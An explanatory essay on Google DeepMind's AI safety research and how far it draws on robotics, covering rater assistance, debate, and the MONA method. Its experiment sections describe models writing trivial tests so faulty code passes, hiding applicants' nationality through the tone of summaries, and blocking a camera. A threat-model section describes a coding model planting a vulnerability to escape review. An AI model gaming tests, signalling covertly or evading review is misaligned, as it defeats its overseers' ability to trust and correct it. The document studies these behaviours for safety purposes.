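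### Modelling the people who judge

Sadigh's cars planned around a driver's reactions, whereas the person in Google DeepMind's safety work is more often a rater whose errors can make the training signal less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people checking whether an AI system's statements were true, and looked for ways another AI system could help them.

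Google DeepMind researchers found that combining human and AI ratings based on the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone. For example, an AI rater might be confident about 80% of claims and right about 95% of those, but right about only 60% of the rest. Alone, it would get 88% right. If people who are right 85% of the time rated the uncertain claims instead, the total would rise to 93%. Dragan and Srinivasa's teleoperation software also used confidence, to set how much a robot arm helped the person steering it.

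Giving raters an AI assistant made them more accurate too, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. Shah and Farquhar add that the extra detail can lower overall accuracy. A rater who copies the assistant's verdict can't catch its mistakes, and a well-written explanation may make a wrong verdict more convincing. Jain and colleagues place their study within human-computer interaction, so its concern with how people react to a machine needn't have come from robotics.

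Debate requires a model of the judge as well. In the experiments Shah and colleagues summarised in 2024, language models stood in for human judges. Debate worked significantly worse than giving the judge all the information when the debaters knew things the judge didn't, and it didn't help weak judges when everyone had the same information. The experiments also provided little evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate, which must happen for debate to work with very capable systems. The team thought the arguments were good and the judges were the problem. It therefore set out to train language models to judge more like people, which again meant building a human model, but one learned from data instead of written as a formula.

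### MONA: training one step at a time

Sadigh's method asked people to compare whole trajectories, and Fisac's group asked them to rate advice after seeing its consequences. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", recommends nearly the opposite. Shah was its senior author, and David Lindner, who had worked with him on simulating the past, was a main contributor.

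The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward from an undesired plan that needs at least two steps. For example, a model that writes both a program and the tests for it can make the tests trivial and then write bad code that passes them. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices. MONA changes what each action can earn credit for:

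ordinary reinforcement learning: maximise reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: maximise reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In the coding experiment, an automatic rater scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. This score counted for a tenth as much as the share of tests that the code passed. Suppose careful and trivial tests both get full marks, and the model's code passes 60% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones. Careful tests then earn a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial ones 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. With MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so the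 model gains nothing by making them trivial, even if the overseer doesn't detect the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a general version of this result. When a MONA-trained system acts, it has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about an action's consequences.

### What happened in the experiments

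For the coding test, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 programming problems and kept 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning repeated one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. On the same task, the MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs with each method, MONA models earned less training reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

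In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers set up the data so that the "correct" decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. Correct decisions scored +1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

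With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model beat this limit. Its summaries almost never mentioned nationality, but it had learned to convey it through their tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary treated her finances as healthy when the application described her as Welsh, but warned about her "extremely low margin" when the application described her as English. Changing the nationalities in the applications made the model's decisions much less accurate, which confirmed that it was using them. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made little difference.

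The researchers had penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty doesn't seem to be what taught the model to hide it. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still used tone. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. They also checked whether the trick needed two steps. Early in training it mostly didn't, because an untrained copy of the model reacted to the tone in the same way. Later, the trained model became better than the copy at reading its own summaries.

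The third experiment used a small grid like those in the Berkeley papers. An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. If the intended route takes 8 steps, it scores 0.92. An agent that takes 20 steps to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole scores 1.80. With accurate approval, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents trained to look further ahead blocked the camera more often. MONA also stopped an agent from blocking the camera after it had started out doing so every time.

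A fourth experiment, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the models to collude, but the models never did so consistently, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA prevents collusion. The other results are good evidence that MONA works when researchers have built a loophole into the task. They reveal little about how often such loopholes matter in practice, and the language-model tasks had only two steps.

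MONA discourages plans that people can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. Dragan's AlphaGo story illustrates this drawback. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also can't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

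### Does MONA draw on robotics?

Farquhar and colleagues argue against judging advice by its outcome, as Fisac's group did with RLHS. In a variation on the loan experiment, they let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the copy responded to it. They accept that hindsight can reduce flattery, which MONA can't do. But an assistant whose ratings depend on simulated outcomes has an incentive to influence the simulation, so for systems more capable than people, they expect foresight to be safer when combined with other ways of stopping single-step tricks.

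The method's main precursors also come from outside robotics. The paper cites Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" as having a similar aim, and its proof uses earlier research on causal incentives. Shah has called the basic idea very old and said that the team's main contribution was to show it working with language models. Ordinary RLHF, which rates a chatbot's answers one at a time, is already short-sighted in MONA's sense.

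MONA cites some human-robot interaction research. Knox and Stone trained agents on human feedback with a short horizon in 2012 and presented the work at a symposium on communication between robots and people. Dragan co-wrote a 2024 paper showing that people's preferences can reflect how good an action is for the future. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of research complementary but say that it doesn't focus on reward hacking. They cite Carroll's and Williams's papers as examples of reward hacking and thank Dragan for comments on a draft. They don't cite the papers on assistance games or inverse reward design. Farquhar and colleagues therefore knew the robotics work, but they could easily have developed the method without it.

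### Asking before acting

The robot in the off-switch game asks for permission because it is unsure what the person wants. In her 2024 talk, Dragan said that researchers' plans have to include an incentive for systems to ask for oversight of consequential decisions, but she gave a different reason. She argued that asking before important decisions will give people many chances to correct a system that is honestly mistaken about what they want.

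Google DeepMind's plans rely less on the system's own uncertainty. Shah has said that an AI agent should have to request each permission separately and justify it. The software would require this, as a company might require it of an employee it doesn't fully trust. The rule would apply even to an agent that was certain about its goal, which helps if the agent is wrong about it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) offers another way to get a system to ask humans. It models when to use limited human oversight, without learning the person's reward function or relying on uncertainty about it.

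Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training a chatbot on human ratings (RLHF) rewards a single impressive answer, so the chatbot has little reason to hedge or ask what the user meant. An overseer using MONA could approve of a clarifying question because it will help later, but Farquhar and colleagues didn't test this.

Other researchers still use assistance games for the problem. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a user's possible intentions in ordinary language and defines the shared reward as

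reward = value of the result, given the user's intention − cost of the actions

Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether someone wants a two-page or a three-page report. If the wrong length lowers the value of the result by 0.1 and asking a question lowers it by 0.3, the assistant should write the report without asking. If it is choosing between two recipients for a confidential file, and a mistake would lower the value by 50, it should ask even if it is 95% sure, because the expected loss from not asking is 2.5. The method still needs a model of how users behave, so a wrong model could cause the same errors here as in robotics.

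### Planning for the worst

Safety filters at Princeton and Carnegie Mellon protect a machine against the worst disturbance within some range, even if its main controller is faulty. The second line of defence in Shah and Irpan's plan is likewise meant to prevent severe harm even if training has produced a misaligned model. But Shah and colleagues say that much of the inspiration came from computer security, and they treat the model as an "untrusted insider". When testing defences against misuse, they similarly give the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may try much harder.

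The closest match to a robot's safety filter in Google DeepMind's safety plan is a "shield", which checks that an AI system's actions are safe. However, the plan suggests shields for mistakes, a type of risk it otherwise leaves aside.

The plan also covers only some possible AI systems. It assumes that capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as companies add computing power and research effort, so the team can prepare for the next several generations and leave more powerful ones for later. Shah has said that he usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and that it would be hubris to claim to have foreseen every problem with superintelligence. A safety filter's guarantee has limits too, but engineers can measure the conditions it depends on, such as how slippery a wet road gets, while nobody can yet measure what a future model might do.

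The team's theoretical work on debate comes closer to a true worst case. One protocol from before the 2024 summary lets an honest debater with limited computing power prove facts to a weaker judge, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. A later protocol deals with opponents who break an easy problem into many hard pieces so that nobody can find the false one. The honest debater only has to estimate how likely each piece is to be true, and the dishonest one must then point to a wrong estimate. These ideas come from the theory of computation, which has long studied proofs from untrustworthy sources.

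### Dragan's threat model

Dragan's 2024 talk divided AI risks into misuse, systemic risks, accidents and "optimized misalignment". Shah and Irpan's plan used almost the same four groups six months later. Optimized misalignment requires a system to learn a goal that isn't quite what people want and to be able to pursue that goal competently in situations unlike its training.

Dragan's main example is Shah's coding model, which learns to get its changes deployed and later plants a vulnerability to escape review. As long as someone reviews every change, the model's goal leads to useful work, apart from subtle faults that reviewers miss. Planting the vulnerability becomes its best plan only once the company trusts it enough to let it temporarily run AI experiments with less review. Dragan compares the result to a world full of paperclips, with code changes in place of the paperclips.

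Dragan accepts the point, often raised as an objection, that a model clever enough to do this would know that nobody wants it. But training rewarded the model for something else, and knowing that people would object gives it a reason to hide the vulnerability. The robot that clears away a house of cards, by contrast, does so because it doesn't know that anyone would mind.

Shah and Irpan's definition of misalignment makes the same distinction. A robot that ruins the cards out of ignorance has made a mistake, and they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, to keep severe harm from mistakes rare. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a model with an instinctive bias, or one that training has convinced that a harmful action is good. Even so, the team's main concern is no longer a machine that lacks information about what people want, which was the focus of the early Berkeley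 papers.

Another common objection is that a model couldn't work out a plan it had never practised. Dragan described three ways it might gain this ability:

- To predict what people will write, a model may learn to work out their goals and plan towards them. Later training only has to change the goal.
- A model that imitates people may also pick up their desire for power.
- Developers may use search to train a model on many different goals, until it can plan for a new one without searching.

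Dragan used to think that reinforcement learning wasn't good enough to find such plans, a view she now calls naive. If a model has already learned to plan from text, reinforcement learning only has to find, by chance, a way to direct that ability towards a goal that looks good in training. By April 2025, she had put her name to a plan that describes the arrival of powerful AI systems by 2030 as plausible.

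MONA would help with only part of Dragan's example. If the company trained the model with MONA, planting a vulnerability would earn no credit from later deployments, so training wouldn't teach that plan. But the model could learn to plan from text and use that ability only after its permissions changed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes one incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour from a model that acquired its goals in some other way.

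Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify his job, but doesn't expect it by default. He has argued that developers will probably train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so a model that learns to cheat should learn to raise its score over that period. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. He admits that short-term cheating could still develop into something more ambitious.

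### Robotics as a source of the team's framing

Dragan's account supports the view that the team's way of thinking came from robotics. Her talk moves from a robot arm guessing which object she wanted, through AlphaGo and self-driving cars, to reward models for chatbots. In each example, a machine optimises an objective that someone has specified or inferred imperfectly. She has led the organisation that Shah's team belongs to, and the plan they wrote together covers the same four risks as her talk.

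But the same framing was also available outside robotics. Farquhar and colleagues trace the difficulty of specifying rewards to a 2014 paper by Daniel Dewey, and scalable oversight, another name for amplified oversight, to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. Google DeepMind had a team working on the safety of advanced AI well before Shah joined. Shah named work on AI control by Redwood Research, a safety organisation with no roots in robotics, as the outside research that had been most useful to the company. He has also said that he always expected powerful AI to need reinforcement learning, and that ideas such as debate already assumed it. Robotics probably made these concerns more concrete for Dragan, but the team would likely have had most of them anyway.

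### Are the old methods obsolete?

The rival view is that language models made the group's methods unnecessary. In 2019, Shah needed an algorithm to infer from an unbroken vase that its owner cared about it, but a developer can now ask Gemini for such a judgment. Post-training may also depend less on inferred rewards than the Berkeley papers suggest. Shah and Farquhar's list of results includes a report that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, drives Gemini's safety properties.

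A more practical explanation comes from Shah's account of how companies adopt research. Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to the number of languages it speaks, and a change that improves safety may make something else worse. Shah therefore advises outside researchers to try the simplest method first and to offer things that are easy to add, such as datasets and evaluations. His team increasingly needs people who will implement the obvious solution well rather than search for the ideal one. An assistance game needs a model of the user, a range of possible goals and a planner that uses both. Even if it worked better than RLHF, it would be much harder to add than a dataset.

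The group's methods are largely absent from the team's published work, but nobody has shown that they are obsolete. Language models gave machines common sense about houses of cards, but they didn't solve the problem Dragan raised in 2024 of how to turn that common sense into the objective that training rewards. Dragan now co-leads Gemini's post-training, according to both Shah, whom she manages, and the summary of her 2025 keynote, so she has unusual influence over whether Google tries to solve that problem.
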